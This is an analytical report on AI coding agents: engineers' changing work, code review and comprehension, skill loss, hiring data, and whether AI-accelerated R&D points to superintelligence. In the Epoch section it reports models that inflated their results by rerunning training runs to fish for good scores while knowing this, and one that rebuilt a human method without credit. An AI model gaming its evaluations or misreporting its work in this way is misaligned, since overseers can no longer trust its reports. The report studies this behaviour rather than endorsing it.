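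Students may also avoid computer science because they expect not to find work, so the number of young developers could keep falling even after companies want them again. Starting salaries would help show whether applicants or jobs are scarce, since a shortage of applicants should raise them and a shortage of jobs should hold them down. So far, the evidence is unclear. Young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT came out, but the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that there may have been fewer applicants, or that companies mainly stopped hiring the engineers they would have paid least.

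Researchers should also compare jobs with sales of software. If both stagnated, the reason might just be that customers had less money to spend. If sales kept growing quickly while coders' share of jobs shrank, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people want much more software but wrong that making it will take more engineers.

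## What engineers do when AI writes the code, and whether they can check it

Engineers who keep their jobs may still end up doing different work. Several studies suggest that they spend less time writing code, but there is much less evidence that they have taken over the product manager's job of deciding what to build.

### Where engineers' time goes

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second round, 82% of the 101 participants said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. On average, they reported spending more time on only one of six tasks, reviewing, and the increase was slight. Among people who answered both times, no single task changed significantly, but the balance moved from designing, writing and tidying code toward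 reviewing, testing and debugging it. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes.

That sounds more like a technical lead's job than a product manager's. But the six tasks didn't include talking to customers, writing specifications or going to meetings, so the ratings couldn't have shown a shift toward product management. The participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and people who now hand whole tasks to agents have probably moved further from writing code.

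Developers' accounts of how they spend their time may also differ from what they do. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of the developers surveyed said AI had reduced the time they spent coding. But editor logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed per month grew by 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. The AI users may not have spent longer typing, but they were still writing code.

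Engineers now use agents for much more than code. For *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) surveyed employees of JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 89% of the technical staff's evaluations of an agent, the respondent had used it that week for something other than coding, such as analysis, research or planning. The researchers also tracked 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), she made only about 10% more commits. Some of the extra use was probably planning and research that never became code, and some may have been waste. So engineers who move from coding to planning may well use agents for that too.

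In an Atlassian survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The drop may not mean that AI became less useful, because each year it gets harder to remember how long the same work took without it.

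The clearest signs of roles merging come from people who build coding agents. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one of them said that "everyone is basically a full-stack engineer" now, meaning someone who works on every part of a program. Another described product managers building a demo before writing any requirements. These teams are probably well ahead of the dental software company. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists skills needed to direct agents, such as writing specifications that both people and agents can follow, but leaves open whether these skills will form one new job or spread across existing ones. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that engineers design and monitor the process that produces the software and remain responsible for its quality, so they aren't becoming mere managers of agents. So far, the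 studies of engineers' time fit that description better than they fit the description of a product manager.

### What the hiring figures show

If companies wanted product managers in place of engineers, they would presumably advertise for them. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings at tech companies have grown by 56% for product managers and 43% for engineers since the start of 2023. Product managers make up 21% of US hires across five core tech roles, up from 16% in 2021. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the past year. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022.

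At these growth rates, a company that advertised eight engineering jobs for every product management job in early 2023 would go on to advertise about 7.3 (8 × 1.43/1.56). This shift in the wider market is much smaller than the one on some of the teams Andrew Ng describes, which have gone from eight engineers per product manager to one.

A larger share of hires doesn't necessarily mean more hires either. Suppose companies hired 100,000 people in the five roles in 2021, including 16,000 product managers, and now hire 60,000. If 21% of those are product managers, companies now hire 12,600 of them, about a fifth fewer than before, even though their share rose from 16%. Rachitsky reports that hiring has been flat or falling in all five roles, and that product managers have held up best. Their share seems to have grown mainly because companies cut hiring more in the other four roles.

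Openings have grown while hiring hasn't, and Rachitsky thinks this is because good candidates have become harder to find. That may be part of the reason, but the figures for openings cover more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide, while those for hires cover only the United States. Companies could be filling many of the new jobs in other countries.

None of these figures shows whether engineers are changing roles. If an engineer at the dental company starts choosing features but keeps her title, the number of product managers hired doesn't change. If a competitor then hires her as a product manager, she counts the same as someone who came from marketing and has never programmed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to track how many new product managers used to be engineers, and ask people who still have the title of engineer how often they decide what to build. For now, the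 figures fit companies hiring a slightly different mix of people at least as well as they fit engineers becoming product managers.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

People who direct agents have to decide which code to accept. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests that agents had made to popular Python projects by November 2025. The projects merged 77% of them. The rate was 90% for Codex, 76% for Claude Code, 69% for GitHub Copilot, 54% for Cursor and 38% for Cognition's Devin. Codex made nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall rate drops to 55%.

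These rates are a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) point out that Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, while Copilot can open a draft by itself. Codex's rate therefore leaves out work that people have already rejected. In their own sample of about 112,000 pull requests from summer 2025, half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within about 30 seconds of being opened. Nobody can review much code in that time, although the developer may have read it in Codex before opening the pull request.

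Popescu and colleagues also checked how long the code lasted by following 1,560 commits from each of five agents and from people for three weeks. All the commits came from merged pull requests. Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact after three days, and the share was lower for every agent. People also later changed more of the code in files that agents had worked on. The differences were small, and a rewrite isn't always a repair, since somebody may just be reformatting a document. Developers may also rewrite an agent's code more readily because getting another version takes so little effort.

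A more worrying result comes from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), which compared open-source projects that had started accepting agents' pull requests with similar projects that hadn't. It measured two signs of trouble. The first was static-analysis warnings, which are likely faults flagged by a program that reads code without running it. The second was cognitive complexity, which is how hard code is to follow, for instance because conditions are nested inside other conditions.

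| Change after a project adopted agents | No earlier sign of AI tools (401 projects) | Already used AI editors (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more (not significant) |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | 18% more | 19% more (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | 35% higher | 43% higher |

The researchers adjusted for the size of each project, so the extra complexity isn't just a result of having more code. Projects that already used AI editors fared worst, because their code became harder to follow without any clear gain in output. But complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents, so agents probably didn't cause all of the 43%.

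More complex code doesn't necessarily have more bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' code was no more likely to introduce defects. In some comparisons it was less likely to, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. The comparison may have favored the agents, because people may give them easier jobs and reviewers had already rejected some of their worst code. Complexity may also cause problems later. The dental company's text reminders could work perfectly for a year before an engineer has to change the rule for Monday appointments and finds it spread over six files.

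These studies cover code from 2025, and newer models may write simpler code. But in November 2026 the blogger Chris Paxton, who thinks agents are "really, really good at writing code now," complained in *What Remains of Software Engineering* about their "sprawling, hideous amalgamations of code."

### Whether reviewers understand what they approve

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, 82% said developers still review most or all AI code by hand before merging it. But 58% said they understand what the code is meant to do without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review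 and benefits if people think human reviewers can't cope. Respondents also judged their own understanding, which they may have overestimated or underestimated.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, directly tested how well 54 computer science students understood programs they had built with help from AI. The students built a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board and altered rules. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others had to write the program themselves, helped by a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general explanations and snippets of up to five lines. Afterward, everyone answered 12 questions about their own program and then had 20 minutes to add features to it without the agent.

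The students with the agent finished the game faster and made fewer mistakes, but they did much worse on the questions. One of them said, "I didn't have to think at all." They had only a small advantage when they added features, even though they started from better programs. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

With the agent, beginners built games as good as those of stronger programmers, but the stronger programmers understood theirs better. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without looking. The groups had only seven and six students, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with. Even the careful reviewers understood their programs less well than the average student who had written the code themselves.

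Unlike an engineer who will have to repair the reminders next month, the students had no reason to think they would need to understand the program later. Some professionals also limit the problem by handing over less at a time. For software that customers rely on, developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small jobs that took a minute or less. An engineer can follow changes that small, but she gives up much of the time an agent working alone could save her.

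### An experiment on learning with AI

Finding faults in an agent's code takes skills that engineers have usually learned by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn these skills when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once.

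The researchers randomly gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program keep running. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by now, but it could see each person's code and write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

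Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference may be slightly smaller, because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. It was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that could have been due to chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

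How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
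| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so curiosity, rather than the approach, may explain why some programmers learned more. But the group without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned to find faults by working through them. If so, an agent that fixes its own errors before anyone sees them could leave people with less practice. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents because people don't have to think about what to ask at each step.

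The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show what happens over a career. Other results are mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test, and part of the gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help made them worse at working alone afterward, mainly when they had asked for solutions rather than hints. People can evidently still learn while using AI, but at work a deadline gives them a strong reason to ask for the solution.

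Companies therefore need supervisors who can spot a subtle fault, but they now delegate the work that used to teach people how.

### Ways around the problem

Supervisors may still need these skills, because agents fail at a large share of long tasks and somebody or something has to check what they produce. One argument that they won't compares agents to compilers. Hardly any programmer reads the instructions a compiler produces, and most couldn't make much sense of them. But programmers can ignore that output because compilers almost never mistranslate a program.

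Engineers can do some of the checking with automated tests, without reading the code. An engineer who knows that each patient should get one text can test for that, however complex the program is. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu recommend thorough tests for projects that use agents, along with regular tidying and reviews that look for complexity. Tests work less well if the agent writes them too. If a clinic asks for texts to go out at 10 a.m. the day before an appointment, an agent that misinterprets this as 24 hours before may write tests that check for 24 hours, and they will all pass. Somebody still has to compare the timing with what the clinic asked for.

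Paxton proposes letting agents review each line, which he thinks they now do much better than people. A person would read the agent's report and judge whether the change was worth making. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations already have agents review code that the same agents wrote.

This works less well if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each reviewer finds 80% of the faults it sees. Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots would leave four faults (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). If both have the same blind spots, the second finds nothing new and 20 faults remain. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst quoted by Kerner, wouldn't rely on the agent that wrote the code for the final check. A different company's model may help, though models trained on similar code could still share many blind spots. Most people in the survey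 said a person usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer flags, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch faults the AI missed.

Companies can also save human attention for the riskiest changes, as Osmani recommends. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of its own low-risk changes go out without human review. CodeRabbit also counts the defects each engineer introduces, and sends more of an engineer's work to human reviewers if she ships risky changes without asking for a review. This is sensible, but it works only if the company can tell which changes are risky and later finds out which ones failed. In the survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach customers.

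These methods reduce how much code people have to read, but people may still need just as much expertise. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) follows an expert who built and deployed a product with agents and looked at little of their code. He still relied on years of experience in design and testing to set up the work and recognize when it was going wrong. This is only one case, but it suggests that supervisors need experience writing code more than they need to read every line.

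New engineers might gain that experience in other ways. Anthropic points to settings in Claude Code that explain the work or help the user learn while doing it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could respond to a lazy request, such as a pasted assignment with nothing added, by asking the user to review the code and describe the change in technical terms. Users may resist this, because the students in their study preferred working with the agent even though they knew they understood less.

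Tests without AI may be a stronger incentive to practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests, where AI is banned. The contests may select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice, so the result doesn't prove that a ban makes anyone learn. But an employer could test whether candidates can find a fault without AI, and candidates who expected such a test would have a reason to practise.

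Practice also costs money. A junior engineer who fixes bugs by hand is slower than one who delegates them to an AI agent, and she may leave for a competitor once she is good at it. Companies can put off paying for practice because they employ plenty of people who learned to program before agents existed. Someone who started at 22 in 2020 could still be reviewing code in the 2060s. Any shortage of capable reviewers would develop slowly, and AI reviewers may be good enough by then that it doesn't matter. If they aren't, companies could need about ten years to train replacements, since Laurie Voss says junior developers used to take about that long to become senior.

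## Does automating software engineering mean superintelligence is near?

A shortage of people who can check AI-written code would matter in the 2040s only if that code still needed checking. Some people expect superintelligence long before then, and point to programming as evidence. There are two independent arguments for this. One is that a machine that can do such hard work must be close to doing everything else. The other is that AI that writes good code helps people build better AI, which could help bring about superintelligence.

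### The argument from a demanding job

The argument that programming is a sign of superintelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software engineering is one of the most demanding jobs people do.
2. AI now does most of it.
3. Anything that can do a demanding job can also do easier ones.
4. So AI can do nearly all intellectual work, or soon will, and superintelligence is near.

AI writes most of the code at some companies, but OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results on real work suggest that it doesn't yet do most of a programmer's job.

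Even if AI could do an average engineer's whole job, that would not show that superintelligence is near. A superintelligence has to be better than the best people. An AI that matched the average worker in every office job would transform the economy, but it would not be superintelligent.

### What makes a job demanding

People who call programming demanding may mean that it takes unusual ability, long training or a lot of experience, or just that it pays well. Jobs rank differently on these measures.

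Programming takes a lot of ability, judging by how many people try to learn it and give up. It takes less training than some other professions. A developer usually needs a bachelor's degree, while an American dentist has typically studied for about eight years. Developers' average pay of $148,000 reflects how much employers want their work and how few people can do it. If a million more people learned to program, pay would fall even though the work would be just as hard.

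Experience matters most for this argument, because much of what people learn from it is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. Engineers have plenty of this knowledge, but they have also published an enormous amount of code, along with manuals and answers to one another's questions. A dental receptionist knows which patients will cancel if nobody phones them and which need a few minutes of reassurance, but hardly any of that is in writing. Her job takes less training and pays less than an engineer's, but an AI company would have much more trouble finding examples of it to train on.

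### Moravec's paradox

It is reasonable to expect a person who can do a demanding job to be able to do easier ones. An engineer who can design a database could probably learn to run a clinic's front desk in a few weeks. She can already recognize a face, hear that a caller is worried and remember what a colleague told her yesterday. Employers rarely test for these abilities because nearly every applicant has them.

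A machine that can write software may still lack abilities that most people have. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer. It feels hard because people aren't very good at it, so its difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine.

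The paradox only shows that tasks may rank quite differently in difficulty for machines than for people. It doesn't mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Adding two small numbers is easy for both, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. Machines have also become good at some things that Moravec's example suggested would be difficult, such as recognizing speech.

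This report's definition of superintelligence covers only intellectual work, so it doesn't require a robot that can clear a table. But AI's abilities are just as uneven within intellectual work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could program an experiment for Epoch but mistook its own failed runs for a discovery, an error that many people who can't program would have avoided.

### AI's proofs of famous problems

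Mathematics is an even more extreme case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model had found the core of another refutation ten days earlier, with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to find one since 1859.

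These results are better evidence than programming that AI can surpass the best people, because no person had solved the problems. They also refute the idea that AI can only repeat what it has learned from people. But superintelligence must surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and being the best at proving theorems doesn't make a system good at anything else. In the same month that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, its agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The agents may have used weaker models, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, but a person who could settle a famous open problem would rarely fail so often.

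Computers can check both proofs and programs, which helps to explain the difference. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's proof came in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An AI can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail, both in training and on new problems, whereas the dental company can't try a thousand versions of its calendar on real patients.

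Even in mathematics, a computer can check only part of the job. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

### How much programming should change a forecast

AI's success at programming is still some evidence that superintelligence is near. How much depends on how likely that success would have been if superintelligence were far away. Let *p* be the probability someone gave to superintelligence being near before learning how well AI programs. Let *a* be the chance that AI would program this well if superintelligence were near, and *b* the chance that it would do so anyway. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

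*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose she starts at 20% and sets *a* at 95%. If she thinks AI would have had only a 20% chance of programming this well with superintelligence far off, she should raise her forecast to 54%. If she sets that chance at 60%, she should raise it only to 28%.

The numbers are made up, but 60% seems more reasonable than 20%. AI would probably have become good at programming early whether or not superintelligence is near, because code is plentiful, a computer can test it, and mistakes in training do almost no harm. Success at a job with none of these advantages, such as a receptionist's, would be stronger evidence that superintelligence is near, even though people find that job easier.

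### Why engineers' jobs don't show that superintelligence is far away

Others argue that AI is not close to replacing everyone, because AI companies are still hiring engineers. These companies have the best models, know how to use them and pay their engineers extremely well, so they would have good reason to stop hiring if AI were about to take over the work.

This is reasonable evidence that today's AI can't do the whole job, but much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in two years. A company needs people as long as AI lacks even one ability that the work requires. Suppose an AI company has 100 engineers, AI's work costs next to nothing, and the elasticity of demand is 1, so the company wants twice as much software when each piece takes half as much human work. When AI does half the work, the company still needs 100 engineers, who now produce twice as much. The number stays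 at 100 when AI does 90% or 99% of the work and falls to zero only when AI can do all of it, so the number of engineers alone wouldn't show how close AI was to doing the whole job.

In practice the fall would be less sudden, because AI would be able to write some kinds of software before others and companies would take time to react. The last 1% could take decades, but we can't tell from steady employment how long it will take. Suppose the probability that AI companies still have engineers is 95% if superintelligence is near and 99% if it is far away. By the formula above, seeing that they do would lower a 20% forecast that superintelligence is near only to 19%.

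Companies may also keep engineers after AI has become more valuable than they are. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one. No company has to make that choice, so an AI could meet this definition while every engineer kept their job. Today's agents seem well short of it. In the survey reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best agents for three months.

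### First to be partly automated, last to be finished

In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue that programming may be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI partly automates and one of the last that it fully automates. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and wants to automate the whole economy.

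Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but they didn't expect this to eliminate most engineering jobs. Compilers and libraries hadn't done so either. They predicted that engineers would spend more time deciding what an application should do, planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams.

That work is harder to automate because it is harder to grade than code. No simple test can show whether an agent understood a customer who didn't know exactly what she wanted, or whether it avoided an early design decision that would be hard to reverse. Engineers might also move into management or product roles, but Erdil and colleagues expect AI to eventually take over those too.

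Mechanize defined full automation as the point when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. The company, which was still hiring engineers, thought this would take an AI that could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. It thought that by then AI would probably have taken over a large share of other office jobs.

The partial automation they predicted has largely happened at the leading AI companies, and the remaining difficulties are much as they described. If they are also right about full automation, companies no longer needing any engineers would be very strong evidence that AI can do most office work, while today's partial automation is weak evidence of it.

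The claim that software engineering will be "one of the last" jobs automated is less certain. It follows partly from their broad definition of the job. If an engineer only has to turn a clear specification into reliable software, AI could fully automate that well before it could do the job of a salesperson or a judge. People may also want humans in some jobs even if AI could do them, and those jobs would outlast engineering.

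### How better coding could speed up AI research

An AI that is good at AI research can help build its successor, even if it can't do a receptionist's job, and much of AI research is software engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging its code, and running a large one involves spreading it over many machines and watching for faults.

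According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents at AI companies already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI did all of this without people, each generation of AI could build the next, which is called recursive self-improvement.

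The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

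The published evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. "Twice as fast" means that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two, not that its models became twice as good. Nobody knows how well the index tracks work that is hard to grade.

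Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question, why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

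Anthropic's employees gave higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how its questions were framed (METR, 2026). One researcher gave a concrete reason to believe the gain was real. Brinsa reports that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more of them. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

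### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing research. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's rose by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect the fastest rate in the industry to have doubled twice by now, but each company has sped up only once.

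This fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all companies together. However, a one-time improvement in training should produce either a single jump or a new steady pace, and it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's researchers can test so many more ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump, but its newer internal models make this hard to believe. The internal models don't rule out a new steady pace.

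Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but gives it less credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers have more ideas has a good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

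where *L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. If *C* stays the same, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). If *C* doubles too, labour only has to double. On this account, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. The argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to buy, though, and the extra computing power might have been much less useful without AI to help write the experiments.

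### From twice the progress to superintelligence

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still adds one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires better methods to add three, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for the uncertainty in METR's figures.

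Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

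The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the total rises from 2 units to 2.8, better methods supply 1.8 of them, and the labour required is 1.8², or about 3.2 times as much. If progress doubles, the same calculation gives nine times as much labour. METR's data isn't enough to tell which figure is right, so the tenfold estimate deserves little weight, even though it is close to the 12 in Anthropic's polls.

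Finally, Cotra argues that the gain may compound, because better AI helps researchers build still better AI faster. She writes that extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year, but she calls this extrapolation "naive." It depends on each improvement in AI speeding up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The assessment made him much more confident in the first stage but only slightly more confident in the other two. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he says that whether progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence "still could go either way."

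The main uncertainty is in the second stage, because more labour may not help if researchers are short of computing power. Demirer and colleagues estimated how hard it is to substitute code and human review for each other. If labour and computing power were just as hard to substitute, and had equal weight, unlimited labour could speed up research by only 26%. By most estimates, progress at Anthropic has already sped up by more than that, so Davidson thinks the strictest versions of this objection are wrong. That conclusion is weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also bought much more computing power for research. Either way, computing power could still become the limit later.

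### When AI had to invent a method

Most of METR's evidence concerns AI that helps people do research. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train a model that had already finished its basic training. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialized AI chip and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that method.

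Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. By a more generous count, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models reported better results than their work justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." A researcher using either model would have had to check everything it reported, which would have used up some of the time it saved.

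The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did better but still fell short, even though they had probably come across the human method in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledgment, while Fable 5.1 tried it and dropped it after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

This was one hard task. Epoch compared the models' results with those of a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. The companies also have stronger models than the ones Epoch could test. The result still weakens the case that AI is about to run AI research by itself.

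This doesn't contradict METR, because AI that can't invent a training method can still program somebody else's idea in an hour. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life." AI can therefore speed up research now, while people choose the ideas and catch the mistakes. For progress to keep accelerating as Cotra's extrapolation requires, AI will probably have to get much better at both tasks, or people will become the bottleneck, as they did in code review.

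### What forecasters now expect

Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Dwarkesh Patel, who had told Amodei that slow adoption was a "cope," now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

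These forecasts don't add much independent evidence, since the forecasters were all responding to the same partly redacted document. Those at AI Futures Project, including Lifland, have also had mixed results so far. Their scenario *AI 2027* described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By November, they thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may be helping researchers more than the forecasters expected while the results arrive more slowly, which would suggest that something else is holding progress back.

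### How to tell acceleration from a stall

One year of faster progress fits very different futures. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 20 in the past year:

| | Past year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting faster pace | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compounding acceleration | 20 | 40 | 80 |

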